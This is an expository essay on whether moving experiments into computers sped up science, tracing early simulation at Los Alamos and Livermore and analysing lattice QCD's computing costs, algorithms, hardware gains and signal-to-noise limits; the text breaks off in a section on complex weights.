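# Did Moving Experiments into Computers Speed Up Science? Evidence from Simulation and Its Bearing on AI Research

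## What it means to move an experiment into a computer

Simulation means computing how a system behaves from a mathematical model instead of observing the system. Physicists began simulating systems on electronic computers in the 1940s. Particle physics, chemistry, materials science, genomics and weather forecasting have since moved much of their experimental work onto computers. A digital experiment runs entirely on a computer, whether it simulates a physical system or tests a program. It needs no furnace or test animal, researchers can repeat it at will, and it gets cheaper as computers improve.

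Whether discovery got faster as a result is a separate question, and about eighty years of history can help answer it. The answer also matters for artificial intelligence research, which is an example of a science where the move is complete, since its experiments already run on computers.

### The first digital experiments

Weapons designers at Los Alamos, the American nuclear laboratory in New Mexico, turned to computing because they could not run an experiment to find out whether a hydrogen bomb would ignite. As the historian Peter Galison recounts in *Computer Simulations and the Trading Zone*, the reaction needed about a hundred million degrees, far hotter than any laboratory could reach, and the equations for heat, radiation and shock waves acting together could not be solved on paper. For the atomic bomb, Enrico Fermi had built a reactor and studied a controlled chain reaction, but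 there was no controlled fusion reaction to study. A first calculation on ENIAC, an early electronic computer, used more than a million punched cards. The results left the designers cautiously hopeful, though the model was much simpler than the bomb.

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam thought of a better method in 1946 while recovering from an illness, according to Eckhardt (1987). He wondered what the chances were of winning a game of solitaire. Calculating them proved laborious, and he realized that he could instead play a hundred games and count the wins. Ulam saw that the same method would work for neutrons in a bomb. In March 1947 his colleague John von Neumann wrote a plan for doing this. A punched card would record each neutron's position, direction and speed, and random numbers would determine how far it traveled and whether the next nucleus scattered it, absorbed it or split. Von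 Neumann estimated that ENIAC could follow 100 neutrons through 100 collisions each in about five hours.

The physicist Nicholas Metropolis named the method Monte Carlo, after the casino town that an uncle of Ulam's often visited. Metropolis (1987), in *The Beginning of the Monte Carlo Method*, adds that Fermi had used the method in Rome in the early 1930s, with a small mechanical adding machine. So the idea was older than the computer, which reduced the work needed to produce each sample.

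Fermi, Ulam and John Pasta then used MANIAC, a machine at Los Alamos, more out of curiosity. They modelled a string as a row of up to 64 points joined by springs whose pull was slightly out of proportion to their stretch. Theory suggested that energy put into one smooth wave would in time spread evenly over all the string's vibrations. Fermi, Pasta and Ulam (1955), in *Studies of Nonlinear Problems. I*, wanted to establish "experimentally" how fast this happened. The energy barely spread beyond the first few vibrations. It passed back and forth among them and then returned to the original one, to within one per cent of its starting value. Mary Tsingou coded the problem and ran it. The report's cover lists her among those who did the work but not among those who wrote it up, and Dauxois (2008), in *Fermi, Pasta, Ulam, and a mysterious lady*, called for her contribution to be recognised.

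Dauxois describes this as the first numerical experiment. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, in an essay in the National Research Council's *Simulation* (2004), likewise credits Fermi's group with inventing the "computer experiment" in 1953. Yet ENIAC had run von Neumann's neutron calculations in the spring of 1948. The later date makes sense if an experiment must be able to surprise the people who run it, because the simulated string behaved in a way Fermi's group had not expected, whereas the neutron runs supplied numbers that bomb designers needed.

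At Livermore in California, Berni Alder and T. E. Wainwright invented molecular dynamics, which follows the motion of every particle in a small sample of matter. Their particles were hard spheres that bounced off one another. The program worked out which pair would collide soonest, moved all the spheres forward to that moment, changed the pair's velocities and looked for the next collision. *Phase Transition for a Hard Sphere System* (Alder and Wainwright, 1957) reported that, with only 32 spheres, the pressure at some densities jumped between two levels. At the lower level each sphere stayed trapped among its neighbours, as in a solid, and at the upper level the spheres traded places, as in a fluid. This was strong evidence that spheres can freeze even with no attraction between them, as a disputed theory had predicted.

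Not everyone was happy to call such runs experiments. According to Galison, the Los Alamos physicists used the word themselves, though Metropolis still put it in quotation marks decades later. Alder and Wainwright (1959), in *Studies in Molecular Dynamics. I. General Method*, wrote of "calculations" and contrasted them with "real experiments". Dellago (2021), in *The first 30 years of computer simulation*, notes that traditionally minded scientists at first looked down on the whole approach.

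### Known theory, measured data and programs

Digital experiments come in three sorts, and it pays to keep them apart, because each leaves a different amount of work for the laboratory.

The neutron calculation is an example of computing from a known theory. Physicists already knew the laws and the collision probabilities, but not what followed from them. The physicist Larry Smarr, in the National Academy of Sciences' *Computation* (1992), credits von Neumann with seeing that a computer could solve the laws of physics for realistic cases and that a scientist could then change the inputs one at a time, as an experimenter would. Once the laws and constants are known, running another trial requires no new measurements.

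Some programs rely on measured data rather than on rules derived from physics alone. Modern programs that predict a protein's folded shape from its chemical sequence were trained on shapes that laboratories had already determined. A prediction may take minutes, but it depends on decades of laboratory work, and a faster computer does little to help where measurements are sparse.

The remaining kind of experiment tests an object that is itself a program. To learn whether a new chess program beats the old one, its maker has them play a thousand games. Training an AI model and scoring its answers is the same kind of experiment. Because the program being tested is the real object, there is no gap between simulation and reality. The test can still differ from the use people have in mind, though. For example, a chess program may beat its predecessor but be a poor teacher.

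Alder and Wainwright's spheres fit the scheme awkwardly, because no substance consists of perfectly hard spheres. Alder and Wainwright counted this as an advantage, because a made-up system with exactly known forces gives a cleaner test of a theory than any natural liquid could, and because the computer keeps the full history of every particle. But such a run tests only the mathematics. Finding out how well real liquids match the spheres still requires measuring a real liquid.

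### Errors that more computing removes, and errors that it leaves

Verification is checking that a program solves its equations correctly. Validation is checking that the equations and inputs describe the real system well enough for the purpose. Uncertainty quantification is estimating how far a computed result may be from the truth and where the error comes from. Builders of weapons and aircraft later formalised all three, but the early physicists were already practising verification.

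Fermi and colleagues monitored the total energy of their string, which should stay constant. They also reran some problems with ordinary, proportional springs, for which they knew the right answer, and the program stayed within about one per cent of it even after 10,000 or more steps. At Livermore, the pressures from molecular dynamics disagreed with older Monte Carlo results but agreed with later, longer Monte Carlo runs. This agreement between two programs built on different principles was good verification, but it provided no validation, because both programs had simulated the same imaginary spheres.

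Statistical error is one kind of error that a faster machine can reduce. It comes from finite random sampling and shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. If single results scatter by an amount σ, the average of N independent ones is uncertain by about σ/√N. A hundred neutrons therefore reduce the uncertainty to a tenth of σ, and reducing it to a hundredth takes ten thousand. By von Neumann's estimate of five hours per hundred neutrons, ten thousand would have taken about 500 hours.

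Approximation error comes from simplifications in the theory that a program solves, and it remains even if the program solves that theory exactly. An early example is von Neumann's 1944 attempt to compute shock waves in a gas. The full equations were too hard for the machinery, so he replaced the gas with a row of beads on springs and assumed that entropy (roughly, the disorder a shock leaves behind) had no effect on pressure. Galison points out that he changed the model to suit the calculating device. Von Neumann hoped that about a hundred beads could represent the 6 × 10²³ molecules of a real gas. Adding more beads would have made the model less coarse, but it would not have corrected the error from ignoring entropy's effect on pressure.

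The scaling exponent is the power to which computing time rises as a problem grows or as the researcher resolves it more finely. In Alder and Wainwright's program, the time needed to give each molecule one more collision grew roughly as the square of the number of molecules, so the exponent was 2. An IBM 704 computed 40 collisions per molecule per hour with 100 molecules and only 2 with 500. Alder and Wainwright explained that a program on a machine with more memory could lower the exponent to about 1 by dividing the box into small cells and checking only nearby pairs. With an exponent of 1, ten times as many molecules would take ten times as long, instead of a hundred times. An improvement like this comes from the algorithm, and it speeds up larger problems more.

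### Four ways to measure a speed-up

"Faster science" can mean at least four things.

- Cost per trial is the money, machine time or arithmetic that one run takes. The usual unit of arithmetic is the FLOP, one operation on real numbers, and computer speed is given in FLOP per second.
- Accuracy at a date is how close the best available result comes to the truth in a given year.
- Time from idea to use is how long a new drug, alloy or forecast method takes to reach the people it is for.
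- Number of findings is a count of results, such as confirmed predictions or solved structures.

Alder and Wainwright's work shows how loosely the first of these connects to the rest. Their 32 spheres went through about 300 collisions an hour on the UNIVAC and 7,000 on the IBM 704, which cut the time per trial by a factor of 23. If the whole gain goes into longer runs, statistical error falls by a factor of the square root of 23, or a little under five. The findings did not improve as smoothly. At one density the first jump from solid to fluid took 95,000 collisions, or about 14 hours on the IBM 704 and 13 days of continuous running on the UNIVAC. Alder and Wainwright put the practical limit for a single problem at about 40 hours, so only a machine above a certain speed could show the jump at that density. Even with the IBM 704, they could not join the two branches of the pressure curve into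 one, and they said that this might take a faster machine.

The measures can also give very different results. Suppose that a calculation has a statistical error of 10% and an approximation error of 5%, and that the same resources now allow 100 times as many trials. The statistical error drops to 1%, but the approximation error stays at 5%. The typical total error (the square root of the sum of the squares) therefore falls from about 11% to about 5%, so a hundredfold gain in trials is roughly a twofold gain in accuracy. If the result feeds into a product that needs ten years of safety trials, the time from idea to use barely changes. The number of findings might rise a hundredfold if it includes every candidate that a computer has proposed but nobody has made.

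So a claim that computing "transformed" a field means little without a stated measure. Cost per trial is the easiest measure to document and makes computing look best. Time from idea to use is closest to what people outside the field care about, and it changes least.

### The missing control group

Even with an agreed measure, nobody can compare the past seventy years of chemistry with the same years without computers. Every rich country bought computers within a few years of the others, and research budgets, laboratory instruments and the number of scientists grew over the same decades. Any of these could have contributed to a rise in discoveries after computers arrived. A fall would be equally hard to interpret, because easier problems tend to get solved first, and a field may need ever better tools just to keep making discoveries at the same rate.

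Comparing fields that used simulation heavily with fields that used it lightly is also unreliable, because scientists adopted simulation earliest where it promised most, so the fields already differed before they used it. And sometimes there is no earlier pace to compare with, as with the hydrogen bomb, because the computation replaced an experiment that nobody could have done.

Two kinds of comparison give partial evidence of how computers affected science. A researcher can separate the gain from hardware from the gain from algorithms by running an old program on a new machine, or a new program on an old problem. If one stage of a project went digital and the adjacent stages did not, a researcher can also compare how long each stage took before and after the change. Neither comparison shows what scientists would have discovered without computers, so any figure for "the effect of simulation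 on science" includes a guess about that.

### Amdahl's law for research

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a program can save no more than the time that part takes to run. The same arithmetic applies to a research project whose stages follow one another.

Let the whole project take a time T, and let p be the share of that time spent in the stage that computing speeds up. That stage takes pT and everything else takes (1 − p)T. If the stage becomes s times faster, it now takes pT/s, and the rest takes as long as before. The new total is (1 − p)T + pT/s. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the overall speed-up S:

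S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit, p/s goes to zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). No computer, however fast, gets past that ceiling.

In a hypothetical case, a new material takes 20 years to get from first idea to market, and discovery takes 20% of that time, or four years. If computing makes discovery 100 times faster, the four years shrink to about two weeks, but the other 16 years of testing, scaling up and certification don't change. The whole path still takes about 16 years, so S is 1.25. The table gives the length of the same 20-year path for other values.

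| Share of the path that speeds up (p) | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.4 years | 16.0 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 11 years | 10.1 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 3.8 years | 2.2 years | 2 years |
| 99% | 2.2 years | 5 months | 2.4 months |

In the top row, the difference between a tenfold and an infinite speed-up is less than five months. In the bottom row, it is two years out of a total of just over two. How much faster computers will get therefore matters a great deal for a field that is almost wholly digital, but very little for one that is one-fifth digital.

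The formula makes assumptions that often fail in research. It treats the later stages as fixed, but a better computed design may fail less often in testing and so shorten a stage that was not moved into a computer. A fast first stage can also lengthen testing by sending the laboratory more candidates than it can handle. The formula also applies only to the time one project takes, and when trials take few resources, researchers may prefer to start more projects. S is therefore a fair first estimate of the speedup from idea to use, but it does not reliably indicate how the number of findings will change.

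A bottleneck is the stage that limits the speed of the whole process, however fast the other stages become. Some thirteen months passed between von Neumann's letter about the neutron calculation and its first runs, although he had estimated that the calculation itself would take five hours. During that time the Army moved ENIAC to Maryland, and Metropolis and Klára von Neumann spent about two months designing a new way to control the machine and two weeks installing it. By von Neumann's estimate, a computer a hundred times faster would have saved only about five hours. Research is compute-bound when its progress depends mainly on how much computation is available. Alder and Wainwright's work was compute-bound in 1959, when simulating 500 molecules for an average of one collision each took half an hour of machine time.

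## How computing power and algorithms made lattice QCD work

Quantum chromodynamics (QCD) is the theory of quarks and the gluons that bind them into protons, neutrons and other composite particles, called hadrons. Its equations date from 1973 and contain few unknown numbers (the mass of each kind of quark and the strength of the force), so QCD is a clear example of computing from a known theory. But the equations are extremely hard to solve. Lattice QCD, the method of solving them on a computer, was limited by computing power for decades, so it is a good case for studying how extra computing power affects a science when little else limits it.

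### Why pen and paper fail

Physicists handle the theory of electrons and light by adding up corrections. The strength of the electric force is about 1/137, so each correction is much smaller than the one before, and a few of them give a very accurate answer. The equations of QCD look similar, but DeTar and Gottlieb (2004), in *Lattice Quantum Chromodynamics Comes of Age*, explain that gluons, unlike photons, carry the charge they respond to (physicists call it colour), so they pull on each other as well as on quarks. The corrections still shrink at distances much smaller than a proton, where the force is weak, but not at the size of a proton, about 10⁻¹⁵ metres.

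Physicists cannot take a proton apart and weigh the pieces. Kronfeld (2008), in *Quantum chromodynamics with advanced computing*, gives a value for the pull between two separated quarks equivalent to about 130,000 newtons, and the pull does not weaken with distance. Long before a quark could escape, the stored energy turns into a new quark and antiquark. The quarks' own masses make up only 1–2% of the proton's mass. The rest comes from the energy of the gluons and the motion of the quarks, which physicists cannot calculate by hand.

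### The lattice, step by step

In 1974 Kenneth Wilson of Cornell University formulated QCD on a grid of separate points in space and time. Five years later Michael Creutz, Laurence Jacobs and Claudio Rebbi at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State showed that a computer could get meaningful results from Wilson's version.

The grid holds a quark field at each point and a gluon field, in the form of a 3 × 3 matrix, on each link between neighbouring points. Physicists also treat time as an imaginary number. This mathematical step turns the quantum sum over all possible histories into a weighted average, with weights that behave like probabilities. For any quantity O,

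⟨O⟩ = ∫ O(U) e^(−S(U)) det M(U) dU / ∫ e^(−S(U)) det M(U) dU

Here U is the gluon field on all the links, S(U) is a number that the theory assigns to that field, and M(U) is a large matrix that describes how quarks move through it. The determinant, det M, accounts for pairs of quarks and antiquarks that briefly appear in empty space. DeTar and Gottlieb describe a large calculation in 2004 that used a grid with 28 points along each direction of space and 96 in time, which required integrating over 67 million variables.

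Only Monte Carlo sampling can handle so many. The program draws gluon fields with probabilities that match the weights and averages O over them. The standard algorithm, hybrid Monte Carlo, gives every link a fictitious momentum and moves the whole field forward in small steps of fictitious time. It then accepts or rejects the new field by a rule that corrects for the errors these steps introduce. The algorithm computes each field from the previous one, so successive fields resemble each other and a computer cannot produce them all at once. *Status and Future Perspectives for Lattice Gauge Theory Calculations to the Exascale* (Joó, Jung and colleagues, 2019) describes an American programme in which 6,000 to 10,000 updates yield only 400 to 500 usable fields.

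Next, the program solves the Dirac equation, the equation of motion for quarks, on each saved field. On a grid, this becomes a system of linear equations, Mx = b, where b is a source at one point and x describes how a quark spreads out from it. Combining the solutions for three quarks gives the amplitude for a proton to travel from one point to another, and the rate at which this amplitude falls off gives the proton's mass. Some projects need a million solutions per field. Sampling the fields also requires solving these equations, because det M affects how the field moves.

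Finally, since real space has no grid, physicists repeat the calculation at several spacings, volumes and quark masses, and extrapolate to zero spacing and the real quark masses. They use a few measured hadron masses to fix the inputs, and the other results are predictions.

More computing power reduces the statistical error by allowing more fields to be generated, and the discretisation error by allowing a finer grid. Neither more fields nor a finer grid removes the error from the quenched approximation, which most calculations used for about two decades. This approximation leaves out det M, and with it the short-lived quark pairs. Physicists accepted the error because including det M multiplies the arithmetic for each new field by a hundred to a thousand, according to Kronfeld.

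### The cost formula and the Berlin Wall

Clark (2021), in *(Traditional) Computing Challenges in Lattice Field Theory*, gives the cost of a simulation with quark pairs, using exponents typical of estimates from the early 2000s:

cost ∝ V^1.25 × a^(−β) × m^(−3), with β between 3 and 6

V is the volume of the lattice, a is the spacing between points and m is the mass of the light quarks. In *HMC algorithm with multiple time scale integration and mass preconditioning*, Urbach, Jansen and colleagues give three reasons for the mass exponent of −3. As the quarks get lighter, the solver needs more iterations, each update needs more steps, and it takes more updates to produce an independent field. Physicists expected each of these to grow as 1/m, so halving the quark mass would take eight times as much computation. The real up and down quarks are very light, so most groups simulated much heavier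 ones and extrapolated.

Physicists called this steep rise in required computing the Berlin Wall. They plotted the computing needed for 1,000 independent fields against the ratio of the pion's mass to the rho's. The pion is the lightest hadron, and the rho is a heavier one. Lippert (2002), in *Cost of QCD simulations with nf = 2 dynamical Wilson fermions*, estimated that computing hadron masses with two light quarks included, as precisely as the best quenched results, would require a machine running at 100 trillion FLOP per second. CP-PACS, the Japanese computer that had produced those quenched results, had a peak speed of 0.6 trillion. Ukawa (2004), in *The future Japanese Physics Program on Teraflops Computers*, estimated that 10,000 updates on the planned successor to CP-PACS would take 118 days at a pion-to-rho ratio of 0.6. At 0.2, close to the real ratio of about 0.18, they would take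 26,238 days, or 72 years.

Making the grid finer also takes much more computing. Halving the spacing in a box of fixed size doubles the number of points along all four dimensions, three of space and one of time, which gives 16 times as many points. The sampling algorithm also slows down by a factor of 2 to 4. Kronfeld writes the total computing as scaling with a^−(4+z), where a is the spacing and z is about 1 or 2, depending on the algorithm. Halving the spacing therefore takes between 2⁵ = 32 and 2⁶ = 64 times as much computing. *Lattice QCD at NERSC by the MILC & Fermilab Lattice Collaborations* (Gottlieb, 2025) uses the factor of 64. If the discretisation error falls with the square of the spacing, 64 times the computing cuts the error to a quarter, and 4,096 times cuts it to a sixteenth. Kronfeld points out that no algorithm can remove the 4 from the exponent, because it is the number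 of dimensions of space-time.

Making each grid more accurate takes far less computing. The simplest lattice equations link a quark to its neighbour by the shortest path. DeTar and Gottlieb describe an improved version that adds longer, indirect paths in proportions that cancel the main error from the grid spacing. This multiplies the computing needed by two or three, rather than by 64.

### From a rough proton mass to the whole spectrum

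In 1983 a state-of-the-art calculation put the mass of the nucleon (the proton or neutron) at 1000 ± 150 MeV (million electronvolts), compared with a measured value of about 939 MeV. The calculation was quenched and simplified the theory in other ways too. *Machines and exascale computing in LQCD* (Krieg, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) reports the result and treats it as the starting point of the record.

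After about ten more years of work, physicists computed a quenched spectrum, meaning a set of hadron masses, on GF11, a parallel machine built by IBM. The quenched spectrum was then the main task of CP-PACS in its first year, from October 1996. The general pattern of masses agreed with experiment, but a slide presentation from the University of Tsukuba, the home of CP-PACS, reports a clear deviation of less than 10% and says that the result completed a calculation pursued since 1981. So it took more than fifteen years to show convincingly that the quenched approximation was wrong by several per cent. Physicists could not have detected an error of that size in 1983, when the uncertainty was 15%. They had to reduce the other errors before they could detect this one, which more computing power would not remove.

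Progress with quark pairs was slower. According to Ukawa's *Aspects of Next-Generation Parallel Computers* (1999), quenched runs on CP-PACS used lattices of up to 64³ × 112 points, while runs with two light quarks used 24³ × 48. The smaller lattice had 44 times fewer points. In 2000 a landmark CP-PACS calculation with quark pairs gave the masses of the light quarks. By 2004 several groups working together had included three kinds of quark and determined a range of quantities to about 3%. The quenched approximation gave visibly wrong values for the same quantities. The nucleon mass was not yet among them, because extrapolating it to light quarks was harder. In 2008, 34 years after Wilson's paper, the Budapest–Marseille–Wuppertal collaboration computed the light hadron spectrum from first principles and reproduced the observed masses with its systematic errors under control. Krieg and colleagues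 call this result a watershed.

The proton's mass was already known, so these calculations served to validate the method and make other lattice results believable. Quarks can't be isolated, so their masses have to come from theory. Kronfeld reports that lattice calculations put the strange quark at 88 ± 5 MeV, somewhat lighter than less reliable methods had suggested. Lattice calculations of the strength of the strong force also became more accurate. DeTar and Gottlieb gave a value of 0.121 ± 0.003 in 2004, and Kronfeld gave 0.1170 ± 0.0012 in 2008, along with a less precise value of 0.1172 ± 0.0022 from high-energy particle collisions. The two methods rely on quite different physics, so their agreement is strong evidence for QCD.

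### What each algorithm removed

Faster machines alone would not have overcome the Berlin Wall. Light quarks produce large forces on the gluon field, which force Hybrid Monte Carlo to take small steps. Each step also requires solving the Dirac equation, which takes longer for light quarks. The new algorithms addressed these two problems separately.

Mass preconditioning, which Martin Hasenbusch proposed in 2001, splits the difficult determinant into two easier ones. If Q² is the matrix for the real light quark and μ is an adjustable extra mass, then

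det(Q²) = det(Q² + μ²) × det(Q² / (Q² + μ²))

The first factor describes a heavier quark, which takes little computation to simulate, and the second corrects for the difference. A matrix is harder to work with when its condition number K, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, is larger. With the best choice of μ, each factor has a condition number of about √K. The smaller condition numbers reduce the forces, which allows longer steps. But the gain was only about a factor of two, because the program still had to solve the original equations for Q² at each step.

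Urbach and colleagues made the same split much more effective by adding multiple time steps. They chose μ so that the part of the force that took the most computation was also the weakest. At their lightest quark mass, this part was on average about 42 times weaker than the full quark force without the split. The program could therefore calculate it rarely and the other parts often. They estimated that plain hybrid Monte Carlo would need about 720,000 matrix multiplications per update at this mass, against 56,500 with their method. The first figure rests on only a few updates, but a comparison with another group's published runs also showed a gain. The gain was larger for lighter quarks, where the computation needed had risen most steeply. The new method was twice as fast at a pion mass of about 665 MeV and seven times as fast at 485 MeV.

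The split also made better integrators usable. An integrator is the rule for moving the field forward by one step, and a fourth-order rule makes much smaller errors than a second-order one when the steps are short. Clark (2006), in *The Rational Hybrid Monte Carlo Algorithm*, explains that higher-order rules had previously performed worse because light quarks made their longer internal steps unstable. Splitting the determinant removed the instability, and switching to fourth order then gave another twofold gain. The switch also lowered the exponent at which computation is expected to grow with volume from 5/4 to 9/8, so a lattice with 16 times the volume should need about 23 times the computation instead of 32.

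None of this made the Dirac equation itself easier to solve. An ordinary solver improves its answer in passes, and in each pass a point exchanges information only with its neighbours. An error spread smoothly over the whole lattice takes many passes to remove, and the number grows as the quarks get lighter. A multigrid solver transfers the smooth part of the error to a coarser grid, where a few passes are enough. Joó and colleagues put the gain at nearly tenfold for light quarks. Setting up the method can take as much computation as 24 to 32 ordinary solutions, and the field keeps changing during sampling. Programs therefore reuse an old set-up and refresh it when the solver starts to slow down. The coarsest grids also contain too few points to use a modern chip fully, so Amdahl's law limits the gain within the solver.

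Better algorithms also exposed old mistakes. For years, groups studying very hot quark matter had used a method whose results depended on the step size, and they rarely checked how large the effect was. Clark's 2006 review describes an exact and faster replacement, rational hybrid Monte Carlo. Philippe de Forcrand and Owe Philipsen compared the two methods and found that, at one typical step size, the older one had overestimated a critical quark mass by 33%. The error was a failure of verification, and running the old program on a faster computer with the same step size would have reproduced it.

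### Separating hardware from algorithms

Running nearly the same program on successive chips gives the cleanest measurement of the speedup from hardware alone. Krieg and colleagues report such a test for the central operation in lattice QCD, which multiplies a quark field by the lattice Dirac matrix. Code written in 2008 ran at about 100 billion FLOP per second on a graphics processor of that year and at about 12 trillion on Nvidia's B200 in 2025. Speed therefore rose roughly 100 times in 17 years, doubling about every two and a half years. Halving the lattice spacing takes 64 times as much computation, so at that rate it would take about 15 years for a fast enough chip to arrive.

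Joó and colleagues ran an old and an improved version of a program on two American supercomputers, Titan and its successor Summit. The table shows the running times. The gains are in GPU time, which is the running time multiplied by the number of GPUs.

| | Titan | Summit | Gain from new hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old program | 4,006 s on 1,024 GPUs | 1,878 s on 128 GPUs | 17 times |
| Improved program | 974 s on 512 GPUs | 439 s on 128 GPUs | 9 times |
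| Gain from new program | 8 times | 4 times | 73 times (both together) |

The improved program appears to give twice the gain on Titan as on Summit, and the new hardware appears to give twice the gain with the old program as with the improved one. There is therefore no single correct way to divide the combined gain of 73 between program and hardware. Part of the hardware gain also comes from using fewer GPUs, which spend less time exchanging data. After further tuning, Clark put the combined gain at about 82.

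Other large figures mix gains from hardware and algorithms even more. Krieg and colleagues cite a 240-fold cut in node-hours between Frontera, a machine without GPUs, and recent GPU machines. A node is one of the separate computers that make up a supercomputer, and one with several GPUs contains far more computing hardware than one without any. The 240-fold figure also includes the gain from a solver that handles many sources in one batch.

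Ukawa's 2004 forecast shows the effect of the algorithm alone, because it kept the planned machine fixed. Splitting the lattice into blocks and using different step sizes for different forces cut the estimated time from 26,238 days to 543, a factor of 48. Ukawa called this "only a paper estimate", but it is plausible because Urbach and colleagues measured a tenfold gain with a related method at heavier quark masses. For light quarks, then, a few years of work on algorithms achieved about as much as a decade of better chips. Joó and colleagues say that the scientific output of lattice QCD has far exceeded what faster hardware alone would have produced. They were arguing for funding for their own field, but the measurements support their claim.

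Access to machines can matter as much as speed. Gottlieb and colleagues began generating their finest set of fields with realistic quark masses in 2014 and had half of it by mid-2018. The work sped up in 2021, when they got early access to Perlmutter, a new machine in California, and slowed again once other users arrived. An upgrade to Perlmutter's network alone cut the time per update from 1.5 hours to about one hour.

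### Machines built for QCD and chips built for AI

For about twenty years, lattice physicists designed many of their own computers. Each point on the grid interacts only with nearby points, so the ideal machine has many simple processors with little memory and very fast links between neighbours. Groups at Columbia University, at Fermilab, in Italy and in Japan all built machines this way. CP-PACS, built in Japan, had 2,048 processors (Iwasaki 2000, *The CP-PACS Project and Lattice QCD Results*). It was the fastest computer in the world in November 1996, but seven years later it was no longer among the 500 fastest.

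Researchers in Britain, at Columbia and Brookhaven, and at the Japanese institute RIKEN designed a later machine, QCDOC, which needed about 20,000 nodes to sustain 10 trillion FLOP per second. DeTar and Gottlieb put the price of such machines at about $1 per million FLOP per second, or $10 million for 10 trillion. QCDOC shared designers and parts with IBM's Blue Gene/L, so designing for lattice QCD helped shape a commercial supercomputer. Some lattice physicists were also programming GPUs through graphics software in 2007, before most scientific centres had GPUs, and several people who wrote the field's main GPU library later joined Nvidia.

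Demand from AI companies now has far more influence on chip design. Lattice QCD needs double precision, which stores numbers to about 16 significant digits, for at least part of each calculation. AI training and use can work with much less precision. The lowest-precision format on recent chips can represent only 15 different numbers, from −6 to 6. According to specifications Krieg and colleagues collected in 2025, Nvidia's B200 performs 40 trillion double-precision FLOP per second, while the later B300 performs only 1.2 trillion. Between these two chips, speed in the lowest-precision format rose from 9,000 trillion to 15,000 trillion FLOP per second. AMD's recent chips have largely kept their double-precision speed, at nearly 80 trillion.

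How much this slows the calculation depends on whether memory or arithmetic is the bottleneck. By Clark's count, the central lattice routine does about one FLOP for every byte it moves in single precision, and therefore about half a FLOP per byte in double precision. Both Nvidia chips move roughly 8 trillion bytes per second, enough for about 4 trillion double-precision FLOP per second. On the B200, memory is the limit, and most of the double-precision capacity goes unused. On the B300, arithmetic would become the limit, and the routine would run at less than a third of the speed that memory allows.

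Programmers can work around much of the loss. Lattice solvers already do most of their iterations in low precision and use double precision to correct the result. Software can also emulate double-precision arithmetic on the chip's low-precision units. Krieg and colleagues cite a demonstration in which this method did two to three times as much arithmetic per watt as the native double-precision hardware. Both methods take programming effort that earlier chips did not require.

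Lattice QCD still has some influence over which machines public centres buy. Two of the 23 benchmarks used to choose JUPITER, Europe's first computer to reach 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, came from this field. But JUPITER has about 23,500 GPUs, and by June 2025 the AI company xAI was running a cluster equivalent to 200,000 GPUs.

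## What more computing power could not settle in lattice QCD

A machine a thousand times faster than JUPITER still could not calculate some parts of QCD. For some quantities, the number of samples needed grows exponentially, so even a huge gain in speed helps little. Other questions stayed open because physicists disputed a method, or because other groups needed years to repeat a calculation.

### Why the proton's signal disappears

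Physicists calculate a nucleon's mass from an amplitude called its correlator, which falls with imaginary time t as exp(−m_N t), where m_N is the mass. At short times the correlator also contains heavier, excited states, which decay faster, so physicists want t to be as long as possible. But the random scatter from one gluon field to the next falls more slowly than the correlator.

Kanwar, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning for lattice QCD*, derive the rate from an argument by Giorgio Parisi and Peter Lepage. The variance depends on the square of the correlator. A nucleon contains three quarks, so the square contains three quarks and three antiquarks, and the lightest state these six can form is three pions. The variance therefore falls as exp(−3m_π t), where m_π is the pion's mass, and the noise, which is its square root, as exp(−1.5m_π t). With N independent fields,

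signal/noise ∝ √N × exp(−(m_N − 1.5m_π)t)

The nucleon's mass (about 939 MeV) exceeds one and a half times the pion's mass (about 135 MeV) by about 737 MeV. Dividing by 197 MeV·fm gives 3.73 per femtometre (fm, 10⁻¹⁵ metres), so each further femtometre of time reduces precision by a factor of e^3.73, or about 42. Making up the loss takes the square of that factor, about 1,750 times as many fields. A computer a thousand times faster would let physicists follow the nucleon for only 0.9 fm longer. Martin Lüscher, in *Computational Strategies in Lattice QCD* (2010), points out that the pion and its stable relatives are the only hadrons without this problem.

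Yet lattice physicists have computed the nucleon's mass accurately, because the excited states' contributions die away exponentially too. Suppose that the first excited state lies 500 MeV above the nucleon. Halving its contribution takes another 0.27 fm of time separation, which requires 7.7 times as many fields, and halving the statistical error multiplies that number by four. The total is a factor of about 31, where ordinary sampling would need 4. The number of fields therefore grows steeply with the accuracy sought, but as a power law rather than exponentially. Kanwar and colleagues likewise warn against treating the exponential as a measure of how hard the mass is to compute.

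Nuclei are much harder to calculate, because the exponent for A nucleons is A times as large. A helium nucleus, with four, would lose a factor of about three million in precision per femtometre. *Nuclear matrix elements from lattice QCD for electroweak and beyond-Standard-Model processes* (2020) reports that high-statistics studies of two and three particles found a much slower loss at intermediate times than the formula predicts. Even so, Briceño (2025) reports that most work on the deuteron, a proton bound to a neutron, still uses quarks so heavy that the pion weighs about 700 MeV. Recent calculations suggest that the proton and neutron do not bind at that pion mass, though the errors are large.

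Better methods can reduce the loss. Physicists can start from combinations of quark fields that contain less of the excited states, which lets them read off the mass earlier. *Signal/noise enhancement strategies for stochastically estimated correlation functions* (2014) describes large gains from a related approach but concludes that, for most correlators, nothing completely removes the exponential loss at late times. *Statistical Angles on the Lattice QCD Signal-to-Noise Problem* (2017) describes a technique called phase reweighting that does remove it but introduces a bias.

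Another approach subtracts from each measurement a function whose true average is zero but which fluctuates with the noise. A neural network can search for such a function. But a project typically has between 1,000 and 10,000 fields, while a lattice with 50 points along each of its four dimensions has more than six million points, so the network fits random features of those particular fields and does badly on new ones.

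### Weights that are not probabilities

Monte Carlo sampling works only if the weights behave like probabilities. In matter with many more quarks than antiquarks, such as the inside of a neutron star, the determinant det M becomes a complex number, and no program can draw a field with a complex probability. Physicists can instead sample according to the size of the weight and move its phase θ into the average:

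⟨O⟩ = ⟨O e^(iθ)⟩ / ⟨e^(iθ)⟩

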